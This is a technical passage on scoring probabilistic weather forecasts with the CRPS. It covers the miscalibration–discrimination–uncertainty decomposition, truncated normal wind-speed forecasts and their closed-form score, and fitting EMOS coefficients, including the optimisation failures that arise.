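The comparison between the overconfident and the climatological forecaster can be put into numbers. Take the forecasts, recalibrate them, and score three things on the same outcomes: the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and the climatological forecast, meaning the distribution of all the outcomes in the sample. Then

mean CRPS = MCB − DSC + UNC

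MCB = CRPS of the original forecasts − CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts

DSC = CRPS of climatology − CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts

UNC = CRPS of climatology

MCB, the miscalibration, is how much recalibration would lower the score. DSC, the discrimination, is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on climatology. UNC, the uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes and measures how hard they are to forecast. Older work calls MCB reliability and DSC resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced the split in 1973 for the Brier score, and it works for proper scores in general. *Calibration in Context* (2026) applies it to classifiers, and *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) applies it to the interval score, which scores forecasts that give only a lower and an upper limit.

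In the example with the varying daily mean, the true distributions are known, so the terms can be calculated exactly:

| Forecast | MCB | DSC | UNC | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 1), ideal | 0 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.564 |
| N(μ, ¼), too narrow | 0.046 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.610 |
| N(μ, 4), too wide | 0.092 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.656 |
| μ as a point forecast | 0.234 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.798 |
| N(0, 4), climatology | 0 | 0 | 1.128 | 1.128 |

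Recalibration is the hard step with real data, because a continuous forecast practically never recurs. The obvious method is to group the days with the same forecast distribution and replace that distribution with the distribution of outcomes on those days. Each group then holds only one day, so the "recalibrated" forecast is a step at that day's outcome and its CRPS is zero. MCB equals the entire score, which makes the split useless. Guillem Candille and Olivier Talagrand ran into this problem when they proposed the method in 2005.

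Hans Hersbach had found a way round it in 2000, for ensembles. Sort the M members and compare, gap by gap, the forecast probability with the observed frequency:

MCB = Σ g_ℓ (ℓ/M − o_ℓ)², summed over ℓ = 0, …, M

Here g_ℓ is the average width of the gap between members ℓ and ℓ + 1, ℓ/M is the forecast probability of an outcome below that gap's upper end, and o_ℓ is roughly the frequency of outcomes below the gap's midpoint. The terms for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = M cover outcomes outside the ensemble's range. UNC is the score of climatology, as before, and DSC is the remainder.

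The method is quick and popular, but Arnold and colleagues raise several objections. Because DSC is a remainder, it can be negative, which makes no sense for a quantity that should measure information. For example, suppose two forecasts are equally common. One puts half its probability on 1 and half on 2, and the outcome is always 3. The other puts half on 0 and half on 3, and the outcome is always 0. The mean CRPS is 1 and UNC is 0.75. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's formula, which counts only the gaps inside the ensemble, gives an MCB of 0.125 and hence a DSC of −0.125, even though the outcome can be predicted perfectly from which forecast was issued. DSC can also differ from zero for a forecaster who issues the same distribution every day. Uniform PIT values are neither necessary nor sufficient for an MCB of zero, although many users read the term as a summary of the rank histogram.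 Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a set of ECMWF course notes, warns that the CRPS of two pooled samples is the weighted average of their scores, but the components do not average this way.

Arnold and colleagues instead recalibrate under an ordering rule. One forecast is higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to exceeding every threshold, and a higher forecast must stay at least as high after recalibration. Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this rule, their method, isotonic distributional regression, picks the one with the lowest mean CRPS on the evaluation data. The original forecasts and climatology both satisfy the rule, so neither can score better than the chosen set, and MCB and DSC can therefore never be negative. A forecast is isotonically calibrated if this kind of recalibration leaves it unchanged, a condition weaker than auto-calibration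 but stronger than threshold or quantile calibration.

One-day rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble had a mean CRPS of 0.75 millimetres, and UNC was 1.21. The isotonic method gives an MCB of 0.34 and therefore a DSC of 0.80, so recalibration would have lowered the mean CRPS to 0.41. Hersbach's approach gives an MCB of only 0.08. Two other methods, which recalibrate each threshold or each quantile separately, give 0.16 and 0.18, but their recalibrated forecasts may not be valid distributions.

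The isotonic figure probably overstates how much a forecaster could gain on new days, because the method fits the recalibrated distributions to the same outcomes it scores them on. For the same reason, even an ideal continuous forecast gets an MCB above zero in a finite sample.

The ordering rule also causes trouble with EMOS, because two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither is higher than the other at every threshold. If no two forecasts can be ranked, the rule imposes no constraint and MCB again accounts for the whole score. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare the distributions only on an interval that contains all the observations, widened until the part left out changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. For example, temperature forecasts of N(10, 1) and N(14, 4) cross at 6 degrees, so they can be ranked if the interval starts above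 that. In one set of neural network forecasts with normal distributions, this raised the share of pairs that could be ranked from zero to about 90% or more.

In the same rainfall study, which also covered Brussels, London and Zurich, the raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical correction improved the CRPS considerably. Among the corrected forecasts, EMOS, which has a fixed distribution shape, discriminated better but was less well calibrated than more flexible methods. The coefficients came from a fixed training period, 2007 to 2014, not a sliding window. As the lead time grew from one to five days, the scores worsened because discrimination declined.

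*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also distinguishes information that the predictors lack from information that a forecasting method discards. Recalibrating forecasts can reduce only the miscalibration. Recovering discarded information requires a method that keeps more of it, and improving the forecasts further requires better predictors or data. For instance, EMOS in its usual form gives the same forecast for two days with the same ensemble mean and variance, even if the days differ in some other respect that affects the wind, and recalibrating that forecast cannot separate them.

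## Why use a truncated normal distribution, and what is its CRPS?

A normal forecast of wind speed gives some probability to impossible negative values. This hardly matters in strong wind. A forecast with a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2 puts less than a millionth of its probability below zero. But with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, 15.9% of the probability is below zero, and the 90% interval runs from −1.29 to 5.29 metres per second.

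The impossible negative wind speeds add little to the CRPS. Since no observation lies below zero, the score includes the integral of F² over negative thresholds every day, but for this forecast that integral is only 0.014 metres per second. The symmetry of the normal distribution is a bigger problem, because outcomes in light wind are skewed. When the forecast is 2 metres per second, the wind can turn out 4 metres per second stronger but at most 2 weaker.

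Cutting the normal curve off at zero and rescaling it gives the density

f(x) = φ((x − μ)/σ) / (σ Φ(μ/σ)) for x ≥ 0, and 0 for x < 0

The divisor Φ(μ/σ), or p for short, is the probability that the original normal distribution puts above zero. The cumulative distribution function is

F(x) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ)] / Φ(μ/σ) for x ≥ 0

The subtraction makes F start at zero. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, 2013) omits it. With μ = σ = 2, that version would start at 0.19 and rise to 1.19, so code based on the paper needs the missing term added.

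### Mean and variance

In standard units, s = (x − μ)/σ, the truncated distribution begins at s = −μ/σ. The slope of φ(s) is −s·φ(s), so the integral of s·φ(s) from −μ/σ upwards is φ(μ/σ). Dividing by p gives the average of s, which is

λ = φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

Integrating by parts in the same way gives 1 − λμ/σ for the average of s². Subtracting λ² leaves the variance in standard units. Converted back to metres per second, these give the formula for the mean used earlier and the matching one for the variance:

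mean = μ + σλ

variance = σ² [1 − λ(μ/σ + λ)]

For μ = σ = 2, λ is 0.2876. The mean is therefore 2.58 and the standard deviation 1.59, although both parameters equal 2. The truncated distribution always has a higher mean than μ and a smaller standard deviation than σ. How far they differ depends only on the ratio μ/σ:

| μ/σ | Probability cut off | Mean, in units of σ | Standard deviation, in units of σ |
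|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The last row is a legitimate forecast. The location can be negative, in which case the distribution is the upper tail of a normal curve centred below zero, and its most likely value is zero. (As μ runs towards minus infinity with a suitably growing σ, the shape approaches an exponential distribution, which can cause trouble in the fitting.)

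The EMOS coefficients describe μ, not the forecast mean. The location μ = a + b · x̄ is linear in the ensemble mean, but the forecast mean is not. When μ rises by a small amount, the forecast mean rises by that amount times the variance of the truncated distribution divided by σ². With b = 0.8, an extra metre per second in the ensemble mean raises the forecast mean by about 0.8 in strong wind, but at a rate of only 0.5 where μ = σ. The forecast mean also depends on the ensemble's spread. In the invented example with μ = 3, raising the ensemble variance from 1.0 to 3.0 widens σ from 2.0 to 2.53 and raises the mean from 3.28 to 3.57 metres per second, whereas the mean of an untruncated normal distribution would stay at 3.

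### Truncation and censoring

Censoring, the approach of the 2004 Stateline paper, leaves the normal density above zero unchanged and assigns the remaining probability to exactly zero. Gneiting and colleagues call the result a "cut-off normal" distribution and trace it to a 1958 proposal by James Tobin. Economists call the corresponding regression the tobit model after Tobin. The distribution's median is μ, or zero if μ is negative, and its mean is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

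| With μ = σ = 2 | Probability of exactly zero | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Censored normal | 15.9% | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Truncated normal | 0 | 2.40 | 2.58 |

Censoring suits quantities that are often exactly zero, such as daily rainfall or the output of a turbine, which produces no power until the wind reaches a minimum speed. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, mention an earlier study that used a censored normal distribution to forecast wind power. The daily maximum wind speed is practically never zero, so a forecast that gave zero a 15.9% probability would be badly wrong. Faulty instruments can record false zeros, though. At the Stateline towers, freezing rain sometimes left the anemometers stuck near zero, and Gneiting and colleagues discarded the affected stretches of data.

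Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), the paper that brought EMOS to wind speed, uses a normal distribution truncated at zero as its predictive distribution. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir describe it this way, as do Baran and Lerch (2014) in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*. The 2010 paper's own terms can cause confusion, because its title includes "heteroscedastic censored regression" and its abstract adds "tobit" in brackets. (Heteroscedastic means that the variance changes from case to case.)

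The mix-up also appears in software documentation. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe an R package that computes scores for many distributions, and they credit the 2010 paper with the censored formula. The package has separate functions for truncation (`crps_tnorm`) and censoring (`crps_cnorm`), and reproducing the 2010 model requires `crps_tnorm`.

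### Deriving the CRPS

The quickest route to the formula starts from the distance form of the score, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|. It is easiest to work in standard units and multiply by σ at the end. Let

z = (y − μ)/σ, r = μ/σ, p = Φ(r)

and let S be a draw from the truncated distribution in these units. Its density is φ(s)/p for s ≥ −r, and since Φ(−r) = 1 − p, its distribution function is F(s) = (Φ(s) + p − 1)/p.

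**Distance to the outcome.** A draw below z contributes z − s and a draw above it contributes s − z. Adding these up requires the integral of s·φ(s)/p from −r to z, which is [φ(r) − φ(z)]/p by the rule for the slope of φ. The result is

E|S − z| = z(2F(z) − 1) + [2φ(z) − φ(r)]/p

**Distance between two draws.** The larger of two independent draws has density 2F(s)f(s) and the smaller has density 2(1 − F(s))f(s). The average distance is the difference between their means, and half of it is

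½ E|S − S'| = ∫ s(2F(s) − 1) f(s) ds = (1/p²) ∫ s(2Φ(s) + p − 2) φ(s) ds

with both integrals running from −r upwards. The only new piece is the integral of s·φ(s)Φ(s). Integrating by parts turns it into (1 − p)φ(r) plus the integral of φ(s)². Because φ(s)² equals φ(√2 s)/√(2π), that last integral is Φ(√2 r)/(2√π). Collecting terms gives

½ E|S − S'| = [Φ(√2 r)/√π − p φ(r)] / p²

**Subtraction.** Both expressions contain the term −φ(r)/p, which therefore cancels. Inserting 2F(z) − 1 = (2Φ(z) + p − 2)/p and multiplying by σ leaves

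CRPS = (σ/p²) [ zp(2Φ(z) + p − 2) + 2φ(z)p − Φ(√2 μ/σ)/√π ]

Baran and Lerch print the same formula, but one term has a y where their symbol for the observation, x, belongs.

When μ is large compared with σ, p and Φ(√2 μ/σ) are both close to 1. The bracket then becomes z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π, which is the CRPS of the normal distribution divided by σ. The two scores are already close at moderate values of μ/σ. For example, with μ = 3σ and an outcome 1.5σ above μ, the truncated score is 0.993σ and the normal score is 0.994σ.

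### A worked example

Take μ = σ = 2 and an observed wind of 5 metres per second. Then z = 1.5, p = 0.8413, Φ(z) = 0.9332, φ(z) = 0.1295 and Φ(√2) = 0.9214. The three terms in the bracket are

- zp(2Φ(z) + p − 2) = 1.5 × 0.8413 × 0.7077 = 0.893
- 2φ(z)p = 2 × 0.1295 × 0.8413 = 0.218
- Φ(√2)/√π = 0.9214/1.7725 = 0.520

so the CRPS is (2/0.7079) × (0.893 + 0.218 − 0.520) ≈ 1.67 metres per second. The untruncated normal distribution with the same μ and σ scores 1.99.

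The truncated forecast scores better because cutting off the lower part moves probability upwards, towards the observation. The average distance between a draw and the outcome falls from 3.12 to 2.56. The truncated distribution is also narrower, so the amount subtracted for spread falls from 1.13 to 0.89, but this offsets less than half of that improvement.

A weak wind reverses the ranking:

| Forecast with μ = σ = 2 | CRPS if the wind is 1 m/s | CRPS if the wind is 5 m/s |
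|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| Censored normal | 0.65 | 1.97 |
| Truncated normal | 0.85 | 1.67 |

The truncated forecast scores better when the wind exceeds about 1.8 metres per second, and worse below that. Censoring lowers the normal score by 0.014 whatever the outcome, because it changes F only at negative thresholds. These comparisons hold μ and σ fixed, but minimum CRPS estimation chooses separate coefficients for each family. For light winds, the truncated model would typically have a lower μ than the normal one.

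Jordan and colleagues give a more general formula that allows a lower and an upper limit, with a point mass of any size at each. Setting the lower limit to zero, with no upper limit and no point masses, gives the truncated normal. Adding a point mass of Φ(−μ/σ) at zero gives the censored normal. An upper limit is useful for wind power, since a wind farm cannot produce more than its capacity. For Python users, scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions* lists formulas from the appendix to Jordan and colleagues' paper.

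### Other families for wind speed

The truncated normal distribution has a light upper tail: far above μ, its density falls like exp(−x²/2σ²). If strong winds occur more often than that shape allows, a forecaster may prefer another family. Five common alternatives are:

- The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wind speed is normal.
- The gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(α−1) e^(−βx). Sloughter and colleagues used a mixture of gamma distributions, one for each ensemble member, in 2010.
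- The truncated logistic distribution, which starts from a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal and cuts it off at zero.
- The generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, with G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)). Extreme value theory recommends it for the largest of many values, such as a daily maximum. The shape parameter ξ controls the upper tail, which is heavy if ξ is positive and ends at a finite speed if ξ is negative.
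- The truncated GEV distribution, which cuts off the GEV at zero and rescales it.

Every distribution in the table has a mean of 2.58 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1.59 metres per second, the same as the truncated normal with μ = σ = 2. The two GEV rows use an invented value of 0.1 for ξ.

| Family | Upper tail | Probability below zero | Chance of more than 8 m/s | Functions in the closed-form CRPS |
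|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | Light | None | 0.16% | φ and Φ |
| Truncated logistic | Exponential | None | 0.5% | Logarithm and exponential |
| Gamma | Nearly exponential | None | 0.7% | Incomplete gamma function |
| Log-normal | Heavier than exponential | None | 1.1% | Φ, logarithm and exponential |
| GEV | Power law if ξ > 0 | Often tiny, sometimes large | 1.0% | Incomplete gamma function |
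| Truncated GEV | Power law if ξ > 0 | None | 1.0% | Incomplete gamma function |

A wind above 8 metres per second is about seven times as likely under the log-normal forecast as under the truncated normal one, although the two have the same mean and variance. With ξ = 0.1, the GEV's power-law tail exceeds the log-normal's only at much higher speeds. The probability of a speed below 0.5 metres per second is 8% under the truncated normal, 3% under the gamma and 0.5% under the log-normal. The log-normal probability is so low because its density always falls to zero as the speed approaches zero.

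All six have a closed-form CRPS, so computing speed does not rule any of them out. The GEV formulas are slower and more delicate because they need special functions and a third parameter. In the R package, they require ξ below 1, because the mean is infinite otherwise. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (Baran, Szokol and Szabó, 2020) derives the CRPS for the truncated GEV and keeps ξ between −0.278 and 1/3 to ensure a finite mean and a skew towards strong winds.

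The log-normal model has an advantage in how it uses the ensemble. Baran and Lerch relate its mean m and variance v directly to the ensemble mean and variance and then convert them:

μ = log(m²/√(v + m²)), σ = √log(1 + v/m²)

The forecast mean is therefore a linear function of the ensemble mean, unlike that of the truncated normal. But m must be positive, and a negative intercept can make it negative when the ensemble predicts near-calm conditions. The truncated normal avoids this problem because μ can take any value.

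The GEV can give probability to negative wind speeds, which is the problem that truncation was meant to solve. How much probability falls below zero depends on the data. In one-day to three-day forecasts for 228 German stations, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir found that it exceeded 1% in only about 0.1% of cases and never exceeded 5%. Baran and Lerch found an average of 0.05% and a maximum of 4% in the Pacific Northwest, and 0.33% and 9.46% for ten Hungarian cities. When Baran and colleagues fitted the model separately at 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia, the average was about 2.5%, and in the worst 1% of forecasts the probability below zero was at least 28%.

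Lighter winds probably explain part of the difference. The 90th percentile of observed wind speed was about 10 metres per second in the German data but about 6 in the Hungarian and the larger international data. Truncating the GEV removes the problem without changing the shape of the upper tail. If ξ is positive and μ exceeds σ/ξ, the GEV already starts above zero, so truncation has no effect.

The family that best fits long-run wind records is not necessarily the best for forecasts. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir note that studies of hourly average wind speeds usually fit log-normal, gamma, Rayleigh or Weibull distributions, and that the Weibull often fits best. Those distributions describe all the wind speeds at a site, whereas a predictive distribution describes the wind speed on one day given that day's ensemble. If the ensemble is informative, it accounts for much of the skew in the long-run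 distribution, and the remaining errors can be close to normal.

Some forecasters instead fit a normal distribution to the square root of the wind speed, which is less skewed than the speed itself. The square root cannot be negative either, so this approach still needs truncation or censoring. Baran and Baran tried this for winds 100 metres above the ground at three Hungarian wind farms, and it did not improve on a truncated normal distribution for the speed.

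## How are the coefficients found, and when does the fit fail?

Minimum CRPS estimation is a search over four numbers. For training day i, let x̄ᵢ be the ensemble mean, Sᵢ² the ensemble variance and yᵢ the observed wind speed. The objective, the quantity to minimise, is the mean score over the window:

L(a, b, c, d) = (1/n) Σ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ)

Fᵢ is the truncated normal distribution with μᵢ = a + b·x̄ᵢ and σᵢ² = c + d·Sᵢ², so each term is given by the closed formula from the previous section. Setting the derivatives to zero gives linear equations with an exact solution in ordinary regression, but not here, because the coefficients appear inside φ and Φ. A program therefore has to try some coefficients, compute L, and move towards better ones.

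### Keeping the variance positive

Kocsis and Baran write b = β², c = γ² and d = δ², and search over β, γ and δ. Writing b as a square ensures that a higher ensemble mean cannot lower the forecast. Gneiting and colleagues wrote only d as a square, because c never came close to becoming negative.

When d is written as δ², the chain rule makes the derivative of L with respect to δ equal to 2δ times its derivative with respect to d. This is zero at δ = 0 whatever the data are, so a search that follows the gradient never leaves that value. The starting value of δ must therefore be nonzero.

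Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting on a Grid*, keep the original coefficients and use L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts lower limits. Another option is a log link, which makes the logarithm of σ a linear function of the predictors. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis, in *Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, consider the logarithm well suited and warn that linear equations for σ or σ² can cause optimisation problems.

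The log link also changes how σ depends on the ensemble standard deviation S. If log σ = γ + δ·S, each extra metre per second of S multiplies σ by the same factor. With δ = 0.5, a rise in S from 1 to 4 makes σ 4.5 times as large. If log S is the predictor instead, σ follows a power law in S and grows more gently. Wessel and colleagues tried both on British wind speeds and found no difference in performance.

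### Why member weights turn negative

The negative weight in the Hope Airport forecast came from nearly identical members. To see how this happens, suppose that x₂ equals x₁ plus a small difference e, typically 0.3 metres per second. Then

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = (b₁ + b₂)·x₁ + b₂·e

The training data determine the sum b₁ + b₂ well but determine b₂ only through e. Changing the weights from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, −0.1) moves the forecast by about 0.15 metres per second on a typical day. A few chance errors in the window can easily produce a change that large.

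Setting a negative weight to zero and refitting can turn another weight negative, so Gneiting and colleagues repeated the step until no negative weights were left. At Hope, the first refit moved a second weight from 0.01 to −0.09, and the next left weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.25 on the remaining three members. At each step they also recomputed the ensemble variance from the members still in the equation. Over the test period, the estimates of d were mostly above zero in this restricted version and mostly negligible in the unrestricted one. They took this difference as a sign that similar members can hide the link between spread and error.

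Large ensembles of distinct members need a stronger restriction. Scheuerer and Möller had 20 members, each with its own combination of global model and physics settings, which meant 23 coefficients per station. They judged this too many even for a 100-day window, so they split the fit in two:

1. At each station, fit an intercept, a slope on the plain ensemble mean, and a constant variance.
2. Hold those values fixed, pool all 286 German stations, and fit the member weights and two variance coefficients. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

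The second step helped only a little. For truncated normal forecasts for noon with a 70-day window, it lowered the mean CRPS from 0.684 to 0.680 metres per second.

### Running the search

Most studies use the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm. It computes the slope of L with respect to each coefficient, steps downhill, and uses the change in slope between steps to estimate the curvature, which determines how far it goes next. The Nelder–Mead algorithm needs no slopes. For four coefficients, it keeps five trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst with a better one. It is slower but tolerates a rough objective. Wessel and colleagues run BFGS first and switch to Nelder–Mead if it fails.

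IMPROVER, the UK Met Office's post-processing software, uses Nelder–Mead for the whole search. According to the Met Office's *Source code for improver.calibration.emos_calibration*, the developers tried BFGS first but found a bug when they compared its output with results from R. By default the search stops after at most 1,000 iterations. The program issues a warning if the search has not converged or if the last step changed any coefficient by more than 5%. If μ/σ is not finite, the program substitutes a score of 999,999 to steer the search away from those coefficients.

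Both algorithms need a starting point. The R package crch takes the location coefficients from an ordinary linear regression, sets the scale intercept from the residual standard deviation, and starts the other scale coefficients at zero. Starting at zero is safe with the log link, but with squared coefficients it leads to the trap described above. With a sliding window, yesterday's coefficients are another natural starting point, since only one training day has been replaced. Some forecasters take only a single step from there, which makes the coefficients change more slowly.

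Gneiting and colleagues caution that the search may not reach the global minimum and that the result can depend on the start. For a normal distribution, the risk comes from the equation for σ². A draw from the forecast is μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal, so

CRPS = E|μ + σZ − y| − σ/√π

The first term averages absolute values of linear functions of μ and σ, and the second is linear, so the score is convex (bowl-shaped) in μ and σ. If the forecaster uses σ = c + d·S, the objective is also convex in the coefficients, so every local minimum is global. The square root in σ = √(c + d·S²) removes that guarantee. Truncation removes it too, because a draw then no longer depends linearly on μ and σ. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest L takes little compute and helps avoid a poor local minimum.

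In pseudocode, one day's fit for one station and lead time looks like this:

```
days  = last n days with both forecast and observation
start = yesterday's (a, β, γ, δ), with β, γ and δ not zero

loss(a, β, γ, δ):
    for each day i in days:
        μ = a + β² · ensemble_mean[i]
        σ = sqrt(γ² + δ² · ensemble_variance[i])
        score[i] = crps_truncated_normal(observed[i], μ, σ)
    return mean(score)

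(a, β, γ, δ) = minimise(loss, start)
if the search did not converge, or a coefficient is huge:
    try another start, or keep yesterday's coefficients
```

Two maintained R packages cover most of this. Version 1.1.3 of scoringRules, which Jordan, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *scoringRules*, released in September 2024, supplies the score as `crps_tnorm` and its gradient as `gradcrps_tnorm`. Version 1.2-2 of crch, from March 2025, does the whole fit. Its manual page, *Censored and Truncated Regression with Conditional Heteroscedasticy*, shows that the defaults are a censored model and maximum likelihood, so a user has to ask for truncation and the CRPS:

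```
crch(wind ~ ensmean | log(enssd), left = 0,
     truncated = TRUE, type = "crps")
```

The lower limit defaults to minus infinity in crch, in `crps_tnorm` and in the Python function `crps_tnormal` from scoringrules, so leaving it out gives the ordinary normal distribution without an error message. The object crch returns includes a convergence flag, which is worth checking when a program makes thousands of fits a day.

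### The gradient

The slope of the score has a simple general form. If η is any parameter of the forecast distribution F, differentiating the squared gap under the integral gives

∂CRPS/∂η = 2 ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}) · (∂F/∂η) dt

For a normal distribution, raising μ shifts the whole curve to the right, so ∂F/∂μ = −f(t), where f is the density. The integral of F·f is ½, and the integral of f above y is 1 − F(y). Therefore

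∂CRPS/∂μ = −2[½ − (1 − F(y))] = 1 − 2Φ(z), with z = (y − μ)/σ

Φ(z) is the PIT value, so the slope depends only on where the outcome fell within the forecast distribution. It is zero when the outcome equals the median, and it always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of a single extreme observation. The same steps for the scale give

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

This is positive when |z| is below 0.83 and negative when |z| is larger, so a day when the forecast centre missed by less than 0.83σ pulls the fitted scale down, and a larger miss pulls it up.

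For example, take a normal forecast with μ = 3 and σ = 2 and an outcome of 5, so z = 1. The slopes of the score are −0.68 for μ and −0.08 for σ. Raising μ by 0.1 would lower that day's score by about 0.07, while raising σ by 0.1 would lower it by only about 0.008.

The chain rule turns these into slopes for the coefficients. Each day contributes its slope for μ to the slope for a, and x̄ᵢ times that value to the slope for b. It also contributes its slope for σ, multiplied by 1/(2σᵢ) for c and by Sᵢ²/(2σᵢ) for d.

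Truncation adds a term, because changing μ also changes how much of the curve lies below zero:

∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2F(y) + (2λ/σ) · [½ E|X − X'| − E max(X − y, 0)]

Here λ = φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ), as before, and X and X' are independent draws from the truncated forecast. The formula agrees with the scoringRules source code, *Calculating scores for the normal distribution*. With μ = σ = 2 and an outcome of 5, the slope is −0.60, compared with −0.87 for the untruncated normal. At μ = 3σ, λ is only 0.004, so the extra term hardly matters in strong wind.

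### What holds at the minimum

The slopes of L are zero at the minimum, unless a coefficient has hit a limit. In the normal model, the slope with respect to the intercept a is the average of 1 − 2·PIT, so the PIT values average exactly ½ over the training window when this slope is zero. When the slope with respect to b is also zero, the PIT values are uncorrelated with the ensemble mean, so the forecasts in the training data are not systematically too low on windy days and too high on calm ones.

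The scale adds one more condition. If the forecast width is the same every day, the average of φ(z) over the window must equal 1/(2√π), or 0.282, which is the expected value of φ(z) when the forecasts are right. If the width varies, the condition applies to a weighted average in which days with narrow forecasts count more.

These conditions are much weaker than requiring uniform PIT values. Suppose the outcome always lands 0.83σ above or below the forecast centre, equally often. The PIT values are then 0.20 on half the days and 0.80 on the other half, so their average is ½, and φ(z) is 0.282 every day. The fit satisfies both conditions, although the PIT histogram consists of two spikes.

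The conditions also hold only for the days in the window. If an update to the weather model changes its bias, the PIT values of the next few forecasts may average far from ½. A PIT histogram of the training days is therefore poor evidence of calibration, since the fit makes the PIT values of those days average ½. With regional training, the average covers all stations, so forecasts can be too high at one station and too low at another.

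The conditions for the truncated normal are similar, but the extra term in the slope makes the PIT values of a fitted model average ½ plus a small correction that depends on the training data. This correction shrinks as μ/σ grows, and it would average to zero over many days if the forecasts were the true distributions.

### The exponential limit

The truncated normal has a characteristic way of failing. Its density above zero is proportional to

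exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)), which is proportional to exp(μx/σ²) · exp(−x²/(2σ²))

If μ goes to minus infinity while σ²/|μ| stays fixed at θ, the first factor is exp(−x/θ) and the second approaches 1 at every x, because σ² = θ|μ| grows without limit. The distribution therefore approaches an exponential with mean θ. *The Maximal Variance of Unilaterally Truncated Gaussian and Chi Distributions* (2025) derives the matching limits for a fixed mean, with μ going to minus infinity and σ to infinity as μ/σ falls.

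Near this limit, very different pairs of μ and σ give almost the same forecast. Every distribution below has a mean of 3 metres per second. The last column gives how far each one's expected CRPS exceeds 1.5, the lowest possible value if the outcomes follow the exponential distribution.

| μ (m/s) | σ (m/s) | Chance of more than 10 m/s | Added CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.022 |
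| −5.7 | 5.7 | 1.9% | 0.007 |
| −32 | 10.6 | 3.0% | 0.001 |
| −80 | 16.1 | 3.3% | 0.0002 |
| −306 | 30.6 | 3.5% | 0.00002 |
| Exponential | | 3.6% | 0 |

From the third row to the fifth, μ grows almost tenfold while the expected score changes by less than 0.1%. A window of a few dozen days is too short to distinguish these forecasts. If the outcomes in the window are at least as skewed as an exponential distribution, L has no finite minimum and keeps falling slightly as the search moves further out.

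Maximum likelihood has a similar problem, in that the estimate may not exist (*Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions*, 2023). With one μ and one σ for all days, the fitted distribution must match the mean and variance of the data, but a normal truncated at zero always has a standard deviation smaller than its mean. One storm can make a match impossible. For example, 59 days at 2 metres per second and one at 25 have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2.9.

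Kocsis and Baran encountered the failure in their CRPS fits to 60 days of data from a single station. It usually occurred when the training data contained extremely high wind speeds. The search then returned a large negative location with a large scale, which completely distorted the forecasts.

An invented example shows how that can happen when the forecasts for the training days look reasonable. Suppose that on days with an ensemble mean of 3 metres per second the fit gives the fifth row of the table, with μ = −306 and σ = 30.6. With μ this far below zero, the forecast mean rises by only 0.0094 for each unit of μ, so b has to be about 85 for the forecast mean to rise by a realistic 0.8 for each metre per second of ensemble mean. If the ensemble mean then rises to 6, μ becomes −52 and the forecast mean is almost 13 metres per second, instead of the 5.4 that a slope of 0.8 implies. With an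 ensemble mean of 7, μ is 33 and the forecast mean is 41 metres per second, which is hurricane force.

Numerical error makes matters worse. The formula for the score divides by p², and p = Φ(μ/σ) is only 0.0013 at μ = −3σ. A program that computes p as 1 − Φ(−μ/σ) in ordinary double precision gets exactly zero once μ is more than about 8.3σ below zero. The scoringRules code avoids this by reflecting the distribution whenever μ is below −3σ, so that it works with the small tail probability directly. The Met Office code also tests whether μ/σ is at least −3, but an "or" connects this test to the test for finite values, so any finite ratio passes, however negative.

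Kocsis and Baran's remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. They minimise the summed CRPS over the 60 days. If the absolute values of the estimated coefficients add up to more than 50, they add 0.1% of the sum of the squared coefficients:

loss = Σ CRPS + 0.001 · (a² + β² + γ² + δ²) if |a| + |β| + |γ| + |δ| > 50

Ordinary fits never come near the threshold. For the coefficients in the first section's example (a = 1.0, b = 0.8, c = 2.8, d = 1.2), the sum is 4.7. With the same slope of 0.8 at an ensemble mean of 3, the second row of the table has a sum of about 26, which is not penalised, and the third has a sum of about 80. In the hurricane example, the penalty is about 315, compared with a summed CRPS of roughly 90.

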